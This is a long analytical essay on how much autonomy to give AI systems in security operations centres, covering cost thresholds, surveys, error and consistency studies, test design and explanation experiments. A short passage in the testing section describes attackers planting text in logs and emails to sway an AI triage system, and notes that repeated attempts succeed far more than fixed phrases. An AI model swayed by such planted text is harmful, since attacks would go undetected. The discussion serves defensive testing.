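To find out how people weigh these harms, an organisation can ask them, "How many honest employees would you lock out for 40 minutes to stop one thief 90 minutes sooner?" An answer of *n* corresponds to a threshold of 1/(*n* + 1), so an answer of 25 gives a threshold of about 4%, and an answer of 3 gives 25%. Comparing two people's thresholds, along with their guesses about how many flagged alerts are harmless, shows whether they disagree about the system, the harms, or both.

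A high estimate of *F* isn't always biased, because the analyst may know that locking a payroll clerk's account on payday delays everyone's wages, which the CISO's $200 estimate doesn't include. Working out what the last ten wrong lockouts cost would help settle the disagreement.

Rough figures are often enough. If *F* is between $100 and $400 and *L* is between $1,000 and $20,000, the threshold for the account is between 0.5% and 29%. An alert with a 60% chance of being real is above that whole range, so the estimates don't need to be more precise. For the database, if *F* is between $20,000 and $200,000 and *L* is between $5,000 and $100,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 17% to 98%, and the manager should keep the decision until someone narrows the estimates. Some harms don't belong in this calculation. If isolating a ward's monitoring system might harm a patient, the hospital should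 rule that action out first and apply the threshold to the remaining actions.

### Reversibility

A wrong action costs less if staff can undo it and do so promptly. If the SOC could release an account in 10 minutes instead of 40, *F* might fall to $50 and the threshold to 1%. If the employee stayed locked out all weekend, *F* might be $2,000 and the threshold 29%. A SOC might therefore do better to speed up its procedure for releasing accounts before giving the system more authority.

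Having a milder action available raises the threshold for locking an account. The system could instead end the suspicious session and demand a second proof of identity. Suppose this costs an honest employee $5 worth of time and prevents 80% of the loss from a theft. It is then worthwhile when the probability of theft is above 5/4,005, or about 0.1%. Compared with this step, a full lock adds $195 of inconvenience to an honest employee and $1,000 of protection against a thief, so it is worthwhile only above 195/1,195, or about 16%. The threshold was 4% when locking was the only option. A CISO who considers only whether to allow automatic locks may therefore approve far more of them than she needs.

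Separating reversible actions from irreversible ones also helps. Wiping an infected laptop destroys the employee's files and may destroy evidence. Isolating it stops the attack from spreading, and staff can reconnect it later. Once the laptop is off the network, waiting for a person to decide whether to wipe it does almost no harm, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold for wiping is close to 100%. The system could therefore isolate the laptop by itself but should leave wiping to an analyst.

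### Many systems at once

If the system locks two accounts instead of one, *F* and *L* both double and the threshold stays the same. This stops being true when the system locks many accounts at once. With 500 locked accounts, the help desk may need all day to release them, and the cost of each wrong lock might rise from $200 to $1,600. The threshold would then be about 24%.

The probability of theft also changes when many accounts are flagged at once. If 500 employees seem to have made an impossible journey on the same morning, a change to the company's VPN is a more likely explanation than 500 account thefts. The Entra lockouts of April 2025 also had a single shared cause. A system that judges each account separately will miss this pattern, so the CISO can let it lock up to, say, ten accounts an hour and require a person's approval for any more.

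When many people use one machine, the number of users matters more than the number of machines. Isolating one file server may stop 300 people from working, even if the attacker has barely begun to use the server.

### Whether the stated probability is right

The threshold applies to the real chance of an attack, and the system's estimate may be wrong. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the commands on the database come from an attacker, but only 55% of past alerts with that score were real. Isolating the database costs 0.45 × $50,000, or $22,500 on average, while waiting costs 0.55 × $20,000, or $11,000. Acting on the 80% estimate would waste an average of $11,500 per alert. The same error would not change the decision about the account, because 55% and 80% are both far above its 4% threshold.

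Even low thresholds can be hard to reach. In the earlier base-rate example, only 0.9% of the system's flags were real attacks, too few to justify even locking an account. Filtering the alerts first raised that share to 48%, which is enough to lock an account but not to isolate the database.

Many products give a label such as "high severity" instead of a probability, and a language model may write "90% confident" without basing that figure on a count of past cases. The SOC then has to use investigated cases to work out how often alerts with each label were real, separately for each type of alert.

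### A formula based on trust

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, base the decision on trust instead of costs. They grade autonomy from Level 0, where analysts do everything by hand, to Level 4, where they only audit the system and set policy. Their formula for autonomy is

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analyst's trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also lie between 0 and 1. Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, and trust offsets them. Human involvement is whatever remains, *H* = 1 − *A*. Trust has a formula too:

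*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

*E* stands for how well the system explains its decisions, *P* for its past performance and *U* for its uncertainty. The three α weights add up to 1.

An autonomy score of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to Level 2, where the system needs approval for critical actions. A score of 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to Level 3, where it acts by itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. Mohsin and colleagues assign 0.8 to 1.0 to blocking a known malicious internet address, 0.4 to 0.7 to classifying phishing emails with human review, and 0.1 to 0.3 to investigating a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet.

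The paper gives no weights and no way of measuring complexity, risk or trust, so nobody can check those scores against the formula, although they look sensible. The choice of weights can determine whether the system needs approval. Suppose isolating the production database has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9, and the analysts' trust is 0.6. If both weights are 0.5, autonomy is 0.7 and the system may isolate the database by itself, but if both are 1, autonomy is 0.4 and it needs approval.

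With both weights at 1, the formula can also give impossible results. If a task has maximum complexity and risk and nobody trusts the system, its autonomy would be −1. To prevent this for every task, the weights must add up to no more than 1, but then autonomy can never be lower than trust. A system with a trust score of 0.7 would reach at least Level 3 on everything, including the database, and a fully trusted system would have full autonomy whatever the risk.

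The formula's single term for risk also combines *F* and *L*, which should have opposite effects, since serious harm from wrong containment is a reason to wait and serious harm from delay is a reason to act. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, may spread across a network in minutes, so waiting accounts for much of the risk. Mohsin and colleagues give a system that contains ransomware without approval as an example of Level 4, but in their formula a higher risk from ransomware can only reduce the system's autonomy.

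Their measure of trust could also mislead, because good explanations can make up for poor performance. With equal weights and an uncertainty of 0.3, a system that scores 0.9 for explanations and 0.6 for performance has a trust score of 0.73. One that scores 0.2 for explanations and 0.95 for performance has a trust score of only 0.62, although it is better at stopping attacks.

Mohsin and colleagues tried out their framework in a simulated SOC defending a port, in exercises with four attackers and ten defenders. Their assistant, CyberAlly, used a language model based on OpenAI's GPT models and worked mostly at Level 2. They report that investigation time fell from three hours to one, average response time from 8 hours to 90 minutes, and false positives from 70% to 35%. But they describe no control group. They also give no values of complexity, risk or trust for any decision, so the exercises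 did not test the formula. Analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks, and the paper gives no estimate of the harm these caused.

The levels can still help a SOC discuss its tasks in order of difficulty. However, the equation *H* = 1 − *A* excludes a system that locks each account immediately and has an analyst review every lock, which combines high autonomy with a lot of human involvement. That may well be the best arrangement for locking accounts.

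### What organisations delegate now

Several vendors have asked security leaders which actions they let AI or automation take. Sapio Research surveyed 1,350 security and IT decision-makers for Arctic Wolf. In June 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 500 CISOs at private-sector companies with revenue of at least $500 million for Kai (2026). Kai announced the results alongside a new product for fixing vulnerabilities automatically. Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) covers 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors. The table also includes a figure from Darktrace, which surveyed practitioners as well as leaders.

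| Action | Share | What respondents said | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and list the organisation's devices and software | 55% | They allow automation | Kai |
| Carry out narrow actions, such as blocking a malicious address | 53% | They trust AI to do it | Arctic Wolf |
| Rank vulnerabilities by urgency | 49% | They allow automation | Kai |
| Fix vulnerabilities | 32% | They allow automation | Kai |
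| Do basic first-level analyst tasks | 22% | They are ready to automate them | Strike48 |
| Take remediation actions in the SOC with no human involved | 14% | They allow AI to do it | Darktrace |

Kai's three figures fall as mistakes become more harmful. A wrong entry in an inventory does little harm, and staff can reorder a bad ranking, but a faulty fix can take a server down. Harm can't be the whole explanation, though, or nearly every CISO would allow an automatic inventory. Some companies may not have the software, so some of the other 68% may never have refused to let it fix vulnerabilities.

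Kai's 32% is also for fixing vulnerabilities rather than containing attacks. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) specifies that these fixes happen without human approval, but they remove weaknesses that an attacker might use later. 60% of the companies take more than a week to fix a critical vulnerability, but on most days nobody exploits it. Darktrace's 14% is closer to the decision about the employee's account. Comparing only CISOs narrows the gap only a little, because 18% of the CISOs in Darktrace's survey reported high autonomy.

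In Kai's survey of CISOs, 52% named lack of trust in automated decisions as the main barrier to more automation. The same share said that being able to audit and understand the decisions would raise their confidence in automatic fixes, according to Campus Technology. These answers don't show whether the CISOs thought the software was often wrong or that its mistakes would be too damaging.

In Arctic Wolf's survey, 72% believed AI was more capable than humans at identifying threats, but only 53% trusted it with even narrow actions. If both questions went to everyone, at least 19% thought AI was better than people at recognising an attack but would not trust it to block an address. Arctic Wolf attributes the reluctance to fear of acting on a false positive. These respondents may worry more about the harm a wrong block would do than about how often one would happen. However, Cybersecurity Dive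 describes majorities as saying that AI would *eventually* outmatch humans, and if that was the question, respondents could believe this and still not trust AI now. It also reports that blocking malicious addresses and domains was the only activity that most companies "allowed" AI agents to perform. Arctic Wolf writes "trust" instead, which is a different claim, because a company can allow an agent to do something that its staff don't trust it to do.

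The harm from wrongly blocking an address depends on who else uses it. A wrong block may inconvenience nobody if the address belongs to a single server that an attacker has rented. But when thousands of websites share a cloud provider's address, blocking it could cut employees off from services they need all day. A SOC could let the system block single-server addresses like the first and require approval for shared ones.

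In Strike48's survey, 84% of respondents agreed that AI agents should do first-level analyst work, but only 22% were ready to automate even the basic tasks. Some of those who weren't ready may trust the agents but lack the data the agents would need, since Strike48 also describes a "data visibility crisis".

A survey published in October 2026 by Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), found that 25% of teams used AI agents, 20% were piloting them and 20% had no plans to use them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the remaining 35% were examining possible adoption within 12 to 24 months, but Gibson (2026) writes in *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* that they planned to adopt them. Neither article gives the number of respondents. Every survey percentage they report is a multiple of five, so Flashpoint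 may have rounded the figures or had only 20 respondents, in which case the 25% using agents would be five people.

Teams that used or piloted agents had them retrieve information, rank alerts and block addresses, but many remained wary of giving them authority over actions that directly affect operations. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." That is true for the production database, where a wrong isolation costs $50,000 and waiting for the manager costs $20,000. For the employee's account, a wrong lock costs $200 and a slow response to a theft costs $5,000, so a fast agent is better unless it locks accounts wrongly more than 25 times for every theft it stops.

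## Testing for unpredictable errors

To use the threshold rule, a CISO needs to know how often the system is wrong about the kind of alert in question. She can't get this from a single accuracy figure, because it averages easy and hard cases, and in a SOC nearly all the easy ones are harmless.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five ways of organising investigations by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. The best of the five classified about 93% of the alerts correctly, compared with 82% for simply dismissing every alert, but it dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from the attack.

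Tsegai and colleagues then designed a method in which a second agent challenges each conclusion and a third decides whether the evidence is good enough to close the alert. With the same model, this method missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, so the error rate depends on the whole set-up as well as the model. That figure may be too low, because the team designed the method after studying failures on the same alerts.

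### Kinds of failure

The language model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, for example, lacked local context. The SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that big encrypted transfers at night "ticked all the boxes" for theft. In a company with no backups at that hour, the same alert might have been correct. The error will recur every night until someone gives the system the backup schedule. Any exception should name the server, the destination and the hours, because an instruction to ignore all large transfers at night would also hide a real theft.

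Access to more data helps models detect attacks. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), models classified every attack as harmless when given only the alert and a brief overview, but missed at most 4% when they could gather more evidence. However, a search can find nothing because it covers the wrong hour or username. Four of the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues first tested dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when every search came back empty.

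Language models can also make things up in fluent prose. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 229 questions about 25 security incidents and found that some made up answers without any evidence. Making up answers was among the three main causes of failure for only three models, none of them the newest. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, still gave confident wrong answers to 11% and 15% of the questions, often because an early mistake led to later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly on average, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents.

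Software can catch some made-up evidence by checking that every log entry the model cites exists, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from real entries. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran this check in a simulated company of 200 people and found no invented entries. Yet when he let language models close any alert they judged harmless, they removed about 90% of the false positives and also 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected.

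Unfamiliar attacks are harder to test for. Canale's complete pipeline, which combined detection rules, behaviour models and Google's Gemini 4, found 61% of the simulated attacks. The rate was 88% for the attack types he had in view when tuning the rules and 17% for the types he wrote afterwards. Gemini 4 missed none of the attacks that reached it in these runs, so it did not cause the difference. Practitioners disagree about how much novelty matters. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that skilled groups bring tools nobody has seen before, while a CISO said that the attacks his company faced had stayed largely the same for five to ten years.

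A system's behaviour can also change after an update that the SOC did not request. *MARS* (2026), a study of language models that classify suspicious files, used model names that did not refer to a fixed version, and providers withdrew two of the models. An update can improve one test result and worsen another. Canale gave a small model extra training that rewarded correct verdicts. The share of attack alerts it wrongly closed fell from 27% to 16% when training had included every attack type in the test. When he left ten types out of training, the share for those types rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% over six attempts. A vendor could therefore truthfully report better test results for an update that leaves a customer less protected.

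Performance can also decline without an update. Canale set a conventional malware detector to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in one later month it flagged 0.62%.

Finally, attackers can shape what the system reads, because outsiders write some of the text in logs and emails. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed raised this unprompted. In Canale's tests, fixed phrases rarely changed a verdict, but an attacker who could see the verdict and try again succeeded much more often. A SOC that tests only a fixed list of hostile inputs will therefore overestimate how safe its system is.

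### Different answers to the same case

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same alert can get different verdicts. In *MARS*, three models each assessed the same 30 Windows files ten times. Depending on the model, 70%, 87% or 90% of the files got the same result (alert or no alert) every time. For 29 Linux files, the range was 86% to 100%.

Models seem to be less consistent when judging whether code is vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave recent Claude models 26 prompts, ten times each. On average, about 81% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict, but only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten. Open-ended searches vary even more. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of one program produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World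 Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model was consistent across even three identical runs.

Models are more consistent when giving general advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions ten times each and rated 90% to 97% of the questions as consistently answered, though its measure allowed some differences between answers. Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), the model DeepSeek gave different answers to reworded versions of a yes-or-no question about whether to shut down a system immediately when ransomware is suspected.

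A model may give different answers to the same input even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Canale once got the same verdicts on all 169 alerts at zero temperature, but he reports that Gemini 4's answers can still vary. Jajodia and colleagues saw results change across three runs with two older models. They noticed that the models did not always use the same commands and that one wrong command could change the outcome.

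An AI system can give the same verdict on repeated runs but explain it differently. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), a study outside security, ran 70 prompts five times each through Claude Opus 5.5. The label changed on 11 prompts, while the passage cited as evidence changed on 23. An investigator who reruns an old alert may therefore get the original verdict with a different explanation.

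A consistent system can still be wrong, as the backups show, but inconsistency is a useful warning. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that one of its consistency measures predicted whether agents completed general office-type tasks correctly.

Running each alert three times and taking the majority verdict helps only when the system is usually right about that kind of alert. Suppose it recognises one kind of theft in 90% of runs and another in 40%. If the runs are independent, majority voting raises the first figure to 97% and lowers the second to 35%. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, a vote among three investigations missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, while a single quick investigation missed 40.4%. Sending an alert to an analyst whenever the runs disagree is a safer way to avoid missing attacks.

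### What users report

In the 2026 SANS AI Survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. The main complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong output. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* adds that AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of practitioners at least once in the past year, and 9% of them more than twenty times.

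The share of practitioners reporting shortcomings in the tools rose from 45% to 63%, but the share whose organisations used AI also rose over the same period, from 50% to 78%, so the increase in reports doesn't show that the tools got worse. If everyone answered the question but only people in organisations using AI reported shortcomings, the share of those people reporting them fell from 90% to about 81%.

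The figures on misdirection include only the mistakes that people noticed. They also can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how often each person used AI. Twenty misleading answers out of a hundred would be alarming, but twenty out of ten thousand might be fewer than a colleague would give.

### How to test a system

A SOC can learn more from testing its own system than from any survey. The test consists of replaying past incidents, running the system in shadow mode, repeating identical cases and retesting after every update.

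Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs through a working SIEM, gave the AI system one alert at a time and left it to search for evidence. Giving it a complete case file would have skipped the searches, where many of the mistakes began. Anyone running a replay should also hide everything recorded after the alert, such as a password reset or the analyst's closing note, because it reveals the answer. Well-known incidents are a poor choice because the model's training data may include accounts of them. Jajodia and colleagues removed names and reworded descriptions to reduce this problem.

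The replay should include harmless events that resemble attacks, such as backups, a VPN change or an administrator working at night, as well as types of attack that nobody used to tune the system. A simple rule shouldn't be able to pass the test. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only those alerts would have beaten every method the researchers tested. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but it shows how narrow the range of attacks was.

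In shadow mode, the system judges live alerts but cannot act on them, and the SOC records what it would have done. Bromiley told Help Net Security that training can teach people to run a system in parallel "long enough to see where it drifts". The trial should cover at least one month end, one round of software updates and one change to the network, since these make harmless activity look unusual. Analysts should not see the system's verdicts, because these could influence their own decisions, which the organiser will compare with the system's.

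Someone also has to investigate a random sample of the alerts that both the analyst and the system dismissed. Otherwise, an attack that both missed will count as a correct answer for both. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the system had acted. For example, if the system would have locked an account, nobody learns how long the employee would have waited to get it unlocked or what a thief would have tried next.

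*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time although nobody has changed anything. To measure consistency, the organiser can run each of 30 cases ten times on the same evidence. The action matters more than the wording, so two reports that both lead to a locked account count as the same result. Canale paid about $2 for some 160 Gemini 4 verdicts, so the 300 runs would cost less than $4 at that rate, although an agent that runs many searches would cost more.

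The SOC should repeat the replay whenever the model, its instructions or its data sources change, and compare the results case by case. In one method Tsegai and colleagues tested, the model reviewed its own decisions and changed 95 of them, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 right answers into wrong ones. An update that corrected 50 decisions and spoiled another 50 would leave overall accuracy unchanged, even if all the new mistakes were missed attacks. The organiser should hide some cases from whoever adjusts the system, because repeated adjustments can fit it to the test cases without improving it on new ones.

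These tests measure the system. Planting errors to see whether analysts catch them is a separate exercise.

### How many cases are enough

If a system's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the probability that it makes none in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this probability is about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 cases is compatible with a rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a day would average 10 serious errors a day.

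For other sample sizes, a system with a perfect score could still have an error rate as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of test cases. The table shows how many test cases a SOC needs to rule out a given rate of serious errors at 1,000 decisions a day.

| Serious errors to rule out | Error rate | Independent cases needed with no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 1% | about 300 |
| 1 a day | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
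| 1 a week | 0.014% | about 21,000 |
| 1 a month | 0.003% | about 90,000 |

A single serious error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or 16 errors a day.

Canale's study shows that a perfect score on a small sample can be misleading. In his complete pipeline, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and only 25 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of them, but with so few cases, its true loss rate could have been as high as 11%. When Canale ran the same pipeline on three new simulations, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

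To measure how often the system dismisses attacks, the SOC needs to test it on 300 attacks, and harmless alerts don't count towards that total. If only 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, as at the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, it would take three million alerts to collect 300 attacks. A SOC that received 1,000 alerts a day would need more than eight years. Shadow mode can therefore measure false positives fairly quickly, but most of the evidence about missed attacks has to come from replays and staged attacks.

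Related cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If 300 alerts come from 30 incidents, misunderstanding one incident can cause errors on all ten of its alerts. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of alerts per incident and ρ measures how alike the errors within an incident are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 alerts provide about as much information as 55 independent cases. Even after a perfect score, the error rate could still be about 5.5%, or 55 errors a day. Similarly, running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results but still covers only 30 cases.

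### Attackers and shared faults

The assumption that errors are independent fails when attackers choose the cases. If random testing shows a 1% error rate, an attacker who finds one of those errors can exploit it repeatedly, and the system may then fail almost every time. Even an attacker who relied on luck would, at that error rate, have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. The organiser should therefore report red-team results separately from the error rate on ordinary cases.

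A fault in shared software breaks the same assumption, even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many machines by hand. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file made the software try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it.

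Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. According to the company, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file it regularly sends to all its servers. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles web traffic, and most of that traffic took about three hours to recover. The file listed inputs for a machine-learning model that detects bots, but neither this outage nor CrowdStrike's resulted from an AI system's judgement.

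An AI system that locks accounts could spread an error just as widely if every customer received the same faulty update at once. Vendors can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group of machines first and waiting to see whether anything breaks. A customer's own tests help only if they run before the update goes live.

There is little evidence on whether incidents involving AI agents have changed security leaders' trust. An executive at Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for SOCs, says in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that recent high-profile incidents have made leaders warier of agents. The article doesn't name the incidents or give figures from before and after them.

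## Checking whether explanations help

Testing may show that a system is wrong about one in ten of the sign-ins it flags, but an analyst can't tell from that whether a particular alert is wrong. Many security staff hope explanations will let them judge this. In Darktrace's survey, 92% said they couldn't trust a defensive AI tool without understanding how it reaches its decisions, and 74% said they were limiting the AI's autonomy in their SOC until explainability improves. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs.

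If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% claimed to see the AI's reasoning well and were also waiting for better explanations. These answers may be consistent, because a list of reasons beside each alert may be enough when the AI only recommends actions but is little use if the system locks the account before anyone reads it. The statement about autonomy also combines a limit on the AI with a reason for it, so a CISO whose main reason is fear of liability might still agree. People may also overrate how well they understand tools they chose themselves. Darktrace suspects that some of these respondents misidentified the types of AI they use, which makes their claim to see its reasoning well harder to believe.

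### Kinds of explanation

"Explainability" covers several things, and an organisation could have plenty of one and none of another. The table shows what each might look like for the impossible-traveller alert.

| Kind of explanation | What it might show | What it helps someone work out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Distance: 50 points. New device: 30 points. | What raised the model's score |
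| Evidence | Links to both sign-ins, the device record and a new forwarding rule | Whether the facts point to theft |
| Written rationale | "The journey is impossible and the device is new, so the password was probably stolen." | How the facts might fit together |
| Stated confidence | 85% likely to be theft | How much checking the alert deserves |
| Counterfactual | "With a known device, this alert would be low priority." | What to check next |
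| Audit trail | The model version, the data it read, each action and who approved it | What happened, and who is responsible |

Feature attribution usually comes from a method such as SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory. Suppose a model gives the average sign-in a score of 5. Including only the distance raises the score to 40, including only the fact that the device is new raises it to 20, and including both raises it to 85. The distance therefore adds 35 points if it is included first and 65 if it is included second, and SHAP gives it the average, 50. The device gets the average of 15 and 45, which is 30. Together they account for the 80 points between 5 and 85.

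These points describe the model rather than the employee. If she has just switched on a VPN, the model still gives the distance its 50 points, even though the alert is false.

Analysts seem to care more about evidence. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short summary, indicators such as where an email came from, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores during live work. One SOC manager wanted to know how the system had arrived at a confidence score such as 92%, including which logs or past incidents supported it. Ndichu and colleagues think counterfactuals particularly suit SOCs because they suggest what to investigate.

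Rastogi and colleagues also found that participants would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A vendor could therefore make a less accurate system more popular by improving its explanations. The researchers asked what analysts preferred but did not measure whether those explanations led to better decisions.

An executive who answers for the system rarely decides individual alerts, so she needs to know what the system may do and how often it is wrong. After an incident, she also needs a record of what it did. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) recommends giving executives a high-level summary with a detailed audit trail behind it. The advice is sensible, but Rajhans did not test it on executives.

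### Three security experiments

Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One of the styles, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar that people could expand to read a written rationale.

| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
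|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

With 24 people and four alerts each, the hybrid style produced about 17 more correct decisions out of 96 than the confidence bar alone. Counterfactuals did almost as well, but people found them slower and more tiring.

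However, nobody sorted alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any style is better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong. If it was nearly always right, the most persuasive style would also have produced the most correct decisions. The results are consistent with this, since the styles rank in the same order for trust and accuracy. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire, so a higher score only means more trust. Rajhans also says novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, but gives no count.

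Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested *ContextBuddy*, an assistant that learns which groups of network data, such as packet counts, were useful for similar past alerts. It shows only those groups, with SHAP scores for and against each type of attack, and gives no verdict. They trained it on simulated analysts and tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system.

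Each person classified four alerts using all the data and four using ContextBuddy's selection. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. The assistant's own model was right 75% of the time, so people and assistant did better together than separately. But the improvement was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of those came from one kind of alert, harmless traffic that looked like an attack, which nobody had classified correctly using all the data.

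When people could switch between the selection and the full data, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so they may have been tired. They rated their trust in the AI's explanations slightly lower with the selection (4.95) than with all the data (5.23). Because they gave this rating in all three conditions, they apparently had explanations throughout, so the selection probably improved accuracy by giving them less to look at.

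*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests in which people could question a language model in a chat. In one, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background judged two samples of network traffic alone and two with help from GPT-4. None of the participants were professional analysts, and both models are now old.

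| Task | Precision alone | Precision with help | Recall alone | Recall with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 73% | 77% | 91% | 94% |
| Network intrusions | 73% | 78% | 59% | 75% |

Across both tasks, people followed the model's advice to correct a mistake 28 times and kept a wrong answer despite good advice 14 times. That is a RAIR of 67% in Schemmer and colleagues' terms. People also switched from a right answer to a wrong one eight times. Tariq and colleagues don't say how often people resisted bad advice, so we can't calculate the RSR.

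The model's wording seemed to affect whether people followed its advice. In the phishing task, the odds that they did were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite answer, though that may be partly because it was more definite about easy emails. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) also found that assertive wording made people in a simulated SOC more likely to accept recommendations, but they don't give the number of participants.

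The phishing assistant's answers could cite evidence and still be wrong. It referred to specific parts of the email in 98% of its answers, and 9% of its answers were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong answers must have included such references.

None of these experiments compared the same AI with and without explanations. Microsoft's phishing trial didn't either, because every verdict came with an explanation, including plausible ones for the planted errors. To find out what an explanation adds to a verdict, we have to look outside security.

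### Agreement with right and wrong answers

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through a website for small paid tasks. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

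On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

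Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing the AI's highlighting with an expert's brought no significant improvement. They also showed people arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI may help only people who can find the right answer themselves.

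Language models now write explanations that are far more fluent than highlighted words. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages, and seeing an explanation after the AI's answer made them more confident but not more accurate. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

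The other experiments gave 100 people visual puzzles and 80 people LSAT questions, in groups of 20. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was wrong four times in ten.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the correct answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
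| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
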